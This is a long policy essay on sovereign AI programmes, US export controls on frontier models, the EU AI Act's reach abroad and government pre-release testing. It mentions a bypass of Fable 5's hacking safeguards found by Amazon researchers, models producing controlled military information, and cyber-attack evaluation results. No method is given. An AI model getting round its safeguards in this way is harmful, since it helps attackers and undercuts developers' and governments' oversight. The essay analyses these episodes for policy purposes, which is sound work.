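A government that distrusts both American and Chinese developers can try to build its own models. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) counts 46 countries that have put public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to give a country more control over the AI it uses. The EU's Henna Virkkunen called the June suspension "another wake-up call" for Europe.

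Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and Angela Merkel called for a European internet. Kerry uses the episode to show how long distrust can last. But it also shows that distrust may have little effect, because 13 years later European companies still depended so heavily on American technology that one letter from the Commerce Department could interrupt their work.

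Woodward and Rogoyski compare several national programmes. All of them leave the country dependent on someone else.

| Country or bloc | Plan | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €200 billion target, including four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips, and electricity at about twice the American price |
| UK | Twenty times more public computing power by 2030, and an open-weight national model due in late 2026 | Access to American frontier models |
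| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models and a five-gigawatt computing campus | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion for data centres and Arabic-language models | American rules on technology |
| India | Sarvam models trained on Indian languages | Foreign chips and capital |

These programmes differ in purpose as well as size. Sarvam's models serve health and education in languages that American developers have neglected, and India does not need to reach the frontier for that. Britain's national model will come from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts, whereas a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Each of the planned European centres would have less than a fifth as many chips as Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

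The UAE's AI programme is poor evidence that restricting access drives countries to other models. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, more than almost anyone else, so it had a lot of money to spend on independence. It still accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China to get the chips. More generally, about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and most of those partners are American.

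Satellite navigation is a better precedent for the sceptics. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies never fully believe an assurance of access. But a satellite system stays accurate for years after launch, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so a government that wants an independent model has to keep paying for new ones.

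### The cost of the frontier and a layered alternative

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and that of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. A country also needs power lines that take years to build and researchers who already work for the leading developers on very high pay.

A determined government can always afford last year's model, as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, but the latest one is getting harder to afford. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that costs $80 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years, even without cheaper chips. But if a new frontier model also cost $80 million today, and the cost of leading models kept growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, its successor in two years would cost between $460 million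 and $980 million.

They recommend that governments give up on training frontier models and combine several cheaper protections. Governments should negotiate for access as they do for energy supplies, asking for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for allies. Governments should also buy enough domestic computing power to run open-weight or licensed models for ministries and critical infrastructure, which would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million. Independent testing of models costs tens of millions a year, and neighbouring countries can share some of these expenses.

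They suggest that a company or ministry use two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The organisation should store the model's weights itself and regularly practise switching to it. Running the model also requires suitable hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of only 30 countries whose public cloud centres offer such chips at all. K3's weights also came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

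This applies the freight company's backup plan to a whole country, and it is sensible because it works whether or not Washington restricts access again. It would reduce American leverage more than American sales. But it leaves a country exposed in cyber defence, where Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity". They add that most attacks still exploit basic failings such as old software and weak passwords, so poorer states will probably get more protection from fixing those than from any model.

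Falling back on Chinese models has political risks too. In July, reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others to defend open weights in a joint statement. ORF Middle East expects countries that widely adopt Chinese models to face the kind of American scrutiny that buyers of Huawei's telecoms equipment did. Washington could then pressure users of both the American model and its replacement, though it could not delete weights that a Brazilian company had already stored.

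### Whether safety practice spreads with the models

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions make AI less safe when users have no supervised alternative, because users then turn to unapproved tools and to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This is good evidence that people get around an employer's ban. Countries may respond differently to export restrictions, because ministries have lawyers and procurement rules that slow them down.

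The harm from countries switching to other models also depends on what the developers of those models do. In October 2026, Moonshot took the unusual step of removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at hacking as training went on. The company traced this to security content in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage, when the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

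Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one 81 per cent. Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

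Moonshot said it curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It also argued that open models help defenders inspect their own software and that such abilities should spread gradually. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malware and restricting tools that find flaws. The timing does not show that Moonshot was responding to the proposal or copying American developers.

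The decision does show that a developer outside American control can give up some ability for safety and publish how much it gave up. But the commitment is weaker than a fixed limit, because Moonshot measures its models against the best closed ones. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the hacking ability Moonshot may release rises whenever an American developer publicly releases a stronger model. An American delay would, in principle, also hold Moonshot back, so American release decisions could affect users in Brazil even after they had switched to Kimi. However, Moonshot judges its own compliance on its own test, and DeepSeek's rival open-weight model scored higher on that test, at 85.7 per cent.

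### Chip controls as a limit on exit

Defenders of American power have a strong counterargument that Chinese developers need chips, which Washington also restricts. It has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Constantin reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

A shortage of chips limits how many customers a substitute can serve. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If Washington suspended a leading American model again, Moonshot might be unable to serve the customers who wanted to switch. Publishing the weights partly solves this problem, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips.

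Those companies need advanced chips too, which gives Washington another way to exert control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the computing power most countries could import and given preferential access to only eighteen close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. A similar rule today could make it hard for a Brazilian cloud provider to serve Kimi at scale, even though Kimi's developer is in Beijing.

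Chip controls have not stopped Chinese developers so far. DeepSeek built its R1 model under them and in January 2025 claimed results close to those of the leading closed models. Smugglers have also got around the controls. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. The controls probably slow the move to other models more than they prevent it. They also do nothing to make Chinese models safer, because they limit computing power without requiring safeguards. American officials can use them to keep foreign customers dependent on American models, but can't use them to make a Chinese developer such as Moonshot test its models for biological risks.

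### What would show exit winning

Spending by country would be better evidence than the Chinese share on OpenRouter, which low prices would raise even if Washington never restricted another model. The United States might, for example, cut off Brazil but not Germany. If Brazilian spending on American models then fell and stayed low after access returned, while German spending held steady, the restriction would be the likely cause.

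Foreign customers leaving would also have to change what American developers or the White House do. A clear sign would be either of them dropping an access condition because too many of those customers were leaving. If other governments accept terms like those of the UAE, compliance is prevailing over exit, even if many of them also announce sovereign models. If customers leave but Moonshot, DeepSeek and their successors keep removing dangerous abilities from their models before release, American companies will lose business but the safety practice will continue.

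Britain may provide a small, early test when its national model arrives. If ministries move sensitive work to that model and keep it there while better American models are available, they will have given up some capability for control. If they use it only as a backup, American developers will still set the safeguards on the models British officials use day to day.

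## Can a model be supplied on different terms in different countries?

British officials and a freight company in São Paulo usually encounter the same safeguards in an American model. The safeguards stay the same in both countries only while the developer finds it easier or more profitable to offer one set of terms than two.

The Brussels Effect fails if a developer can cheaply offer Europeans one set of terms and Brazilians another, because a European rule then affects only Europe. The United States can restrict supply either way, but a developer that can tell its customers apart could obey an American order and keep serving everyone the order doesn't cover. Such narrow restrictions would also give most countries less reason to turn to Chinese models. Where no government intervenes, the developer decides how much its terms vary.

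### Four layers

For each country, the developer of a hosted model can vary the trained model, its safeguards, the rules on who may hold an account, and the documents it gives to regulators.

The trained model is the most expensive part to vary between countries. A developer can make a second version by giving a finished model some extra training, which is much cheaper than training a new one from scratch. But the developer then has to test both versions and run them on separate groups of chips. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing from the London law firm Slaughter and May, calls serving different models to different regions "often prohibitively compute-intensive".

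A hypothetical example shows why separate pools of chips cost more than a shared one. European customers need 400 chips at their busiest hour, when the rest of the world needs 500. The rest of the world needs 800 at its own busiest hour, when Europe needs 150. A shared pool has to cover only the larger of the two totals, 900 and 950 chips. Separate pools have to cover each region's peak, which takes 1,200 chips, about 26 per cent more.

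A safeguard trained into the model costs more to vary by country than one that runs outside it. If the developer has trained the model to refuse a request, removing that refusal for one country means making another version of the model. A classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can apply a stricter setting to some accounts than to others. The main extra costs are testing each setting and stopping users from switching to the weakest one.

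Developers can easily vary account rules by location, using billing addresses and internet connections to tell where a customer is. American developers already decline to serve China. Varying the rules by nationality is much harder, because a Brazilian living in Boston looks like any other customer there.

Documents are the easiest thing to vary between countries. A developer can send a long risk report to the EU's AI Office and nothing to Brazil without changing any code.

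### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Anthropic was therefore already supplying one model on two sets of terms, although it divided customers by organisation and purpose more than by country.

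Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

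The government was responding to the bypass of Fable's hacking safeguards that Amazon's researchers had found. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the administration's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) relays in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Sacks said, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down while the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

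Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and said the software flaws exposed by the bypass were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. It wanted any decision to block a model to follow a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

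Later tests gave Anthropic's account some support. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had not only found a flaw but shown how to exploit it. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending itself, but its claim is specific enough for CAISI or Amazon to contradict, and neither is known to have done so publicly.

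Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations for the order. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability, which makes a purely technical motive less plausible. These explanations are compatible with one another.

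### The legal basis in export law

The government did not publish the legal basis for the directive. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers under a 2018 law. The regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This would explain why the directive applied to foreigners living in America.

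The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law is harder to apply when officials have to identify what Anthropic was exporting. The clearest candidate is the model's weights, but under hosted access these never leave the company's servers. A control on the weights would therefore not affect ordinary customers, but it would affect foreign employees without permanent residence, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

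The model's answers may also count as controlled exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which predates the directive, argues that existing law already covers them because the rules apply to the content of information, regardless of who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers. Without any jailbreak, each produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category. This supports controls on particular answers, but the directive covered every use of the two models, including help with a customs declaration.

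Rozenshtein considers it "far from clear" that using a model over the internet is an export at all, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such use. The government could still defend a total ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal case then depends on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides disputed.

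### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The directive allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic suspended their access too because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

A developer usually knows where a request comes from but not the user's nationality. With business customers, it may not know who the user is. The freight company's software sends all requests under a single company account, and the person who started the task might be Brazilian, American or both. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance could extend to every internal tool and automated agent that passes work to a restricted model. Each customer would have to know the nationality of its employees and contractors, and control which of them could trigger a request.

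Mistakes could also be expensive. Just Security explains that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer can be liable even when a user has tricked it. If 100 million of Fable's users were foreign and a nationality check caught 99 per cent of them, a million would still get through. The company faced that risk on a Friday evening and had good reason to switch the models off.

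Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted to remove Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. The official's remark about keeping the model locked down supports this, as does a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If Transformer is right, the directive shows little about how well a developer can separate its customers, because officials did not want Anthropic to do so.

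Fable's return fits this reading, but Mythos's fits it less well. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign partners had to wait. Anthropic could separate these customers because Mythos had a short list of known organisations, and a company's home country is much easier to establish than the nationality of each person who works there. Fable had no such list and was never available only to Americans.

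The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day. The events of June showed that a developer could not sort mass-market customers by nationality overnight. With a few months' notice, Anthropic could probably do so by checking identities, as banks routinely do, but it would lose customers who dislike handing over a passport.

### What changed for every user

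Fable came back with the classifier that Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. The government's intervention therefore changed the product for everyone, whereas the GPT-5.6 delay changed only a release date. It is less certain that users became safer, because by Anthropic's account the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. The stricter filter may have slightly inconvenienced customers while doing very little to hinder attackers.

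Anthropic also promised that when a future model materially advances the frontier in areas that matter for national security, it will give chosen US government bodies earlier access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. The company will assign technical staff to help the testers, set aside computing power for government research and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic made these promises only to the US government, but the tests will affect what customers receive in every country.

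A classifier is one of the easier things to vary by country, and Anthropic could have applied its new classifier only to foreign accounts. But that would not have stopped foreign hackers, who can open accounts through an American address. The same problem arises whenever a harm can cross borders, because attackers elsewhere can get the weaker filter by pretending to be in the country that has it.

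### Christoph and Iradukunda on the EU's rules

European rules for general-purpose models have not yet produced a documented change of this kind. Joel Christoph and M. V. Iradukunda disagree about whether to expect one, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both arguments.

*The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (Christoph, April 2026) contrasts the Act with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Companies rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data to comply with the GDPR, and it then made no economic sense to run a weaker parallel system for other countries. Under the AI Act, Christoph argues, a developer can supply the same trained model everywhere but vary the risk assessments and disclosures around it. European customers can get full documentation while everyone else gets the legal minimum. Running these two tiers is cheap because the main expense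 is building the model, which the developer has already done.

Iradukunda reaches the opposite conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (October 2025), written for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and that customising the model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the developers that sign it.

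They disagree less about frontier models than these summaries suggest, because Christoph makes an exception for them. Duties to reduce risk may eventually force changes to the model, and the EU could then shape practice elsewhere if it specified its requirements early enough. The remaining dispute is whether the Code already does this.

The text of the Code supports each argument in part. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data, making the model's reasoning visible and staging access to the model as possible ways to reduce an unacceptable risk. Filtering the training data affects every copy of the model, as Iradukunda's argument requires, but staging access affects only who can use it, so a developer could stage access in Europe while selling freely in Brazil. Since the Code leaves the choice largely to the developer, one that wants to keep the effect inside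 Europe can look for a measure it can apply by region.

Iradukunda's argument is stronger for testing, since the results hold wherever people use the model. If a developer found a dangerous ability while preparing its European report and fixed it only in Europe, it would be knowingly leaving the danger in place abroad, which invites lawsuits and bad publicity even where no law forbids it. But the argument holds only if the European duty leads developers to find something their own tests would have missed, and there is no public example of that yet.

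Even documents might spread to other countries if a regulator standardises them. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, imagines a compliance team preparing its first report for the AI Office, which it could write for Europe alone or in a form that regulators in Tokyo and Canberra could also use. If the Office accepts reports in any form, other countries will design their own templates and the team may end up preparing five separate reports. If the Office requires a standard summary of which model the developer tested, how, and with what access, reusing the European report becomes the easiest choice.

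That essay asked the AI Office to publish a common format before enforcement began in August 2026. The later one warns that companies without clear guidance build their own compliance systems, which differ by country and become expensive to merge. Companies can therefore easily write different documents for each country, but they may be able to use the same ones in several, and the regulator's choice of format affects which they do.

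### The watermark that went worldwide

A European labelling rule has already changed what a frontier developer supplies to the rest of the world. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content in a machine-detectable form. In July, Anthropic and about 190 others signed a separate code on how to do this. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that new Claude models now mark their text "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide".

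Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several next words are equally good. Normally a random number determines which one the model uses, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. The text still reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the pattern it produces.

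A mark is easier to distinguish from chance in longer text. In a simplified case where each choice is between two equally good words, ordinary text matches the key half the time. Three matches in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, but ten in a row only one time in 1,024. A short reply, or a customs code with only one correct answer, therefore carries little or no mark. The Commission has exempted text of 200 tokens or fewer.

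Offering different terms in different countries does not require a second model. The computer scientist Raschka asked why Anthropic did not turn the watermark on only for EU users, since it is applied while the model writes and needs no retraining. Anthropic says it does not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

The law makes it difficult to limit terms by country. Slaughter and May point out that the Act can apply to a provider outside Europe when people use an AI system's output inside the EU. If the freight company asks Claude to draft a letter to a customer in Hamburg, the user is in Brazil but the text goes to Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use in Europe should not trigger the duty on its own, but a provider cannot easily tell in advance which letters will end up there.

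This is a clear de facto Brussels Effect, because Anthropic names the European law as its reason. Slaughter and May suggest that the company may have been avoiding the computing cost of regional versions, but that would be consistent with the Brussels Effect, which relies on such costs. The word "yet" is a better reason for doubt. Some users reacted angrily to the watermark, so Anthropic has a motive to confine it to Europe if it finds a way. The rule also concerns the labelling of text, not weapons or hacking.

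### Cases in which terms did differ

Developers have often been able to treat countries differently when they only needed to know where users were. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Users elsewhere kept their access. The service returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI explained more about how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

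OpenAI could comply by blocking users located in Italy because the order protected people there, regardless of nationality. Some Italians evaded the block by disguising their location, but a privacy regulator can tolerate a few such cases more easily than officials who fear that even one hacker will gain access to a model. During the same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their chats out of training, though it is unclear whether the Italian order prompted this.

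In January 2026 xAI applied one safeguard worldwide and varied another by country within the same product. People had used its chatbot Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and several governments had objected. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users. It blocked the generation of images of real people in underwear or swimwear only in countries where such images are illegal.

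The Grok case shows that the safeguards around a model are technically easy to vary by country. It also shows that the influence of both the sceptics and the EU is limited, because a country without a law against such images got only the protection that X chose to give everyone. Brazil could not rely on another country's ban for any further protection.

Developers can also delay or withhold releases in the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in April 2025, about five months after their American launch. Apple had blamed European competition rules for digital platforms, so the delay was not a response to the AI Act. Meta's licence for some of its 2024 open-weight models that work with images excluded people and companies based in the EU, although a licence cannot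 physically stop someone from copying a file.

In these cases, European rules, or uncertainty about them, changed the product in Europe but not elsewhere. Slaughter and May expect the AI Act to cause more such delays. But Google and Apple both launched in the EU within months, so holding a feature back gave them time to adapt it, not a lasting way to avoid the market. Delaying a whole frontier model is also less attractive than delaying a single feature, because European business customers could sign with a competitor in the meantime.

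### Weakened encryption and the forecast of weaker AI

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that Washington will turn such differences into policy. Close allies would get better models sooner, while other countries would get versions that the developer has delayed, limited or made easier to withdraw. The article cites the arms trade as a precedent, since the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies a less capable version. The United States would have more control over a hosted model than over a fighter aircraft, because the supplier can change what the model does after delivery.

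Encryption is a closer precedent because it was mass-market commercial software. In the 1990s, American export rules generally limited the strength of the encryption that companies could sell abroad. The browser maker Netscape offered an American edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Making two editions was easy because key length is only a setting.

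Limiting exported software to weaker encryption did not protect American interests for long. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and American companies complained that they were losing business. The government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export regulations in 1996 and greatly relaxed the limits in January 2000. Software around the world continued to support the weak keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and servers, including some US government servers, to use them.

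This history supports one part of the forecast, that a developer can sell a weaker version abroad if the weakness is easy to switch on. Anthropic already does something similar with Fable and Mythos, which are the same model with different safeguards. A government could tell Anthropic to offer Mythos only to organisations in approved countries, and the June approvals came close to that for a while.

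Such a system may not fail as the encryption limits did. A small foreign company could build a strong encryption product from published mathematics, but building a substitute for Mythos takes a large computing centre and skilled researchers. A developer can also replace a hosted model without leaving old copies on customers' machines, so a weakness is less likely to persist for 15 years. But Chinese open-weight models can already handle ordinary business tasks, so a weakened Fable would push the freight company towards Kimi, much as 40-bit keys pushed customers towards foreign encryption.

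So far the forecast fits the most dangerous models better than general products. When Fable returned, customers in São Paulo got the same version as customers in San Francisco, and GPT-5.6 also went on general release. No American developer is known to sell foreigners a deliberately weaker version of a mainstream model. The *Chicago Policy Review* article itself accepts that American leverage lasts only while American models are well ahead and allies trust the terms of access.

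### How far each layer carries a rule abroad

A rule that forces a developer to change the trained model will probably affect the model supplied in every country, because a second frontier model costs so much to make and run. The theoretical case for a Brussels Effect is strongest for such rules, but the evidence for it is also weakest. No European duty is yet known to have changed a frontier model's weights, and the Code often lets a developer choose another way to reduce the risk.

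Whether a safeguard can vary by country depends more on the kind of harm it addresses than on the cost of a second setting. Anthropic had to apply its new classifier everywhere because a hacker can attack from any country. X could vary its image filter because it was responding to national laws on what people may create. Rules against cyberattacks and biological weapons should therefore spread further than rules on offensive content, whether the EU, the US or the developer sets them. The watermark falls between these cases because AI-written text crosses borders easily, but a better method of sorting that text could still confine the mark to Europe.

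Account rules are least likely to spread to other countries when they depend on location or on a short list of organisations. Italy's order affected only Italy, and American Mythos customers regained access before foreign ones. Rules based on nationality are harder to confine in a mass market, at least until developers check their users' identities. If they start doing so, the US government will be able to exclude foreigners without disrupting access for American customers, who would then have less reason to object.

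Documents will mostly stay with the regulator that demanded them unless governments agree on a common format. A developer can test a model to satisfy the AI Office or CAISI, then supply it in Brazil without showing Brazilian officials the results.

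## Which governments test models before release, and who relies on the results

Some governments test models themselves before customers can use them, so they do not have to wait for the developer's documents. If UK AISI finds a weakness two weeks before launch, the developer can retrain a classifier or postpone the release, and few people outside will notice. After launch, any change to the model may break software that customers have built around it, such as a freight company's customs system in São Paulo.

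A tester can also influence countries that have no access to the model before release. UK AISI decides which dangers to test for, how long the model may keep trying and how well defended the simulated target is. If Brazil's government accepted the institute's results and ran no tests of its own, it would accept those choices too, and British practice would become a Brazilian standard without either country passing a law.

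How much testing a government can do also depends on whether other governments test the model first. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 20 April and gives the model to American officials on 1 March for 30 days. British testers who get it when that review ends, on 31 March, have 20 days before the launch. If the American review runs two weeks over and the launch date stays the same, the British testers have six days.

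### Britain and the American place in the queue

The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results the following Monday. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary computer systems. The result is therefore little evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

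Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

This access began to look less secure on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it. No developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations did get access.

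A likely reason, reported by Politico on 24 September, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official's justification was "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It is unclear whether the request came before the launch of Mythos 5.1 or whether Anthropic had held the model back on its own.

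The policy did not exclude Britain from all pre-release testing. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, according to a government statement in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American officials could have tested the model first and still left UK AISI some time to test it before the launch.

The White House dropped its request in October after Narayan lobbied against it. On 12 October Narayan said the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, the minister said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the restored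 access also covers Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British institute had needed Washington's consent to test models from a laboratory in its own city.

The United States still gets access to models first. For models that go through the preview under Executive Order 14409, Britain can be second at best.

Observers disagree about what the episode means for UK AISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against McBride's forecast, though the forecast is only a few weeks old. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the loss went beyond Britain, since UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. On that view, an American review that sidelines the British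 could leave everyone with a worse test.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could require tests of models that developers sell in Britain. Such a law would have done little in this case, because Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

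### The EU's wait for Mythos

In April, while British testers were publishing results, most European governments knew only what Anthropic had told them. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. According to The Decoder, only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had learned how the model worked but had not been able to test it.

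The EU made slow progress towards getting access in May. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the European Parliament on 6 May that the office's discussions with Anthropic had not led to access. In the same week, Anthropic declined to meet members of the Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI saw a chance to look more helpful than Anthropic. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new model that can find and exploit software flaws, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

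The Decoder attributes Europe's weak position to a lack of testers who could work with developers as technical equals. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but its pay scales were rigid and hiring took months, while UK AISI, its British counterpart, could pay above standard rates. This probably explains why developers went to UK AISI first. It does less to explain the difference between the two companies, because OpenAI made its offer to the same understaffed Office.

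Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Mythos. A final decision would probably need further approval, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic agreed in June to give the EU access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), but that month the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5. Both Anthropic and the American government had restricted the model, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, so it is hard to say how much of the delay each caused.

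ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. The European Commission announced on the 10th that ENISA was testing the model and had previously received OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use.

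| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Early access, results published within a week | No access reported |
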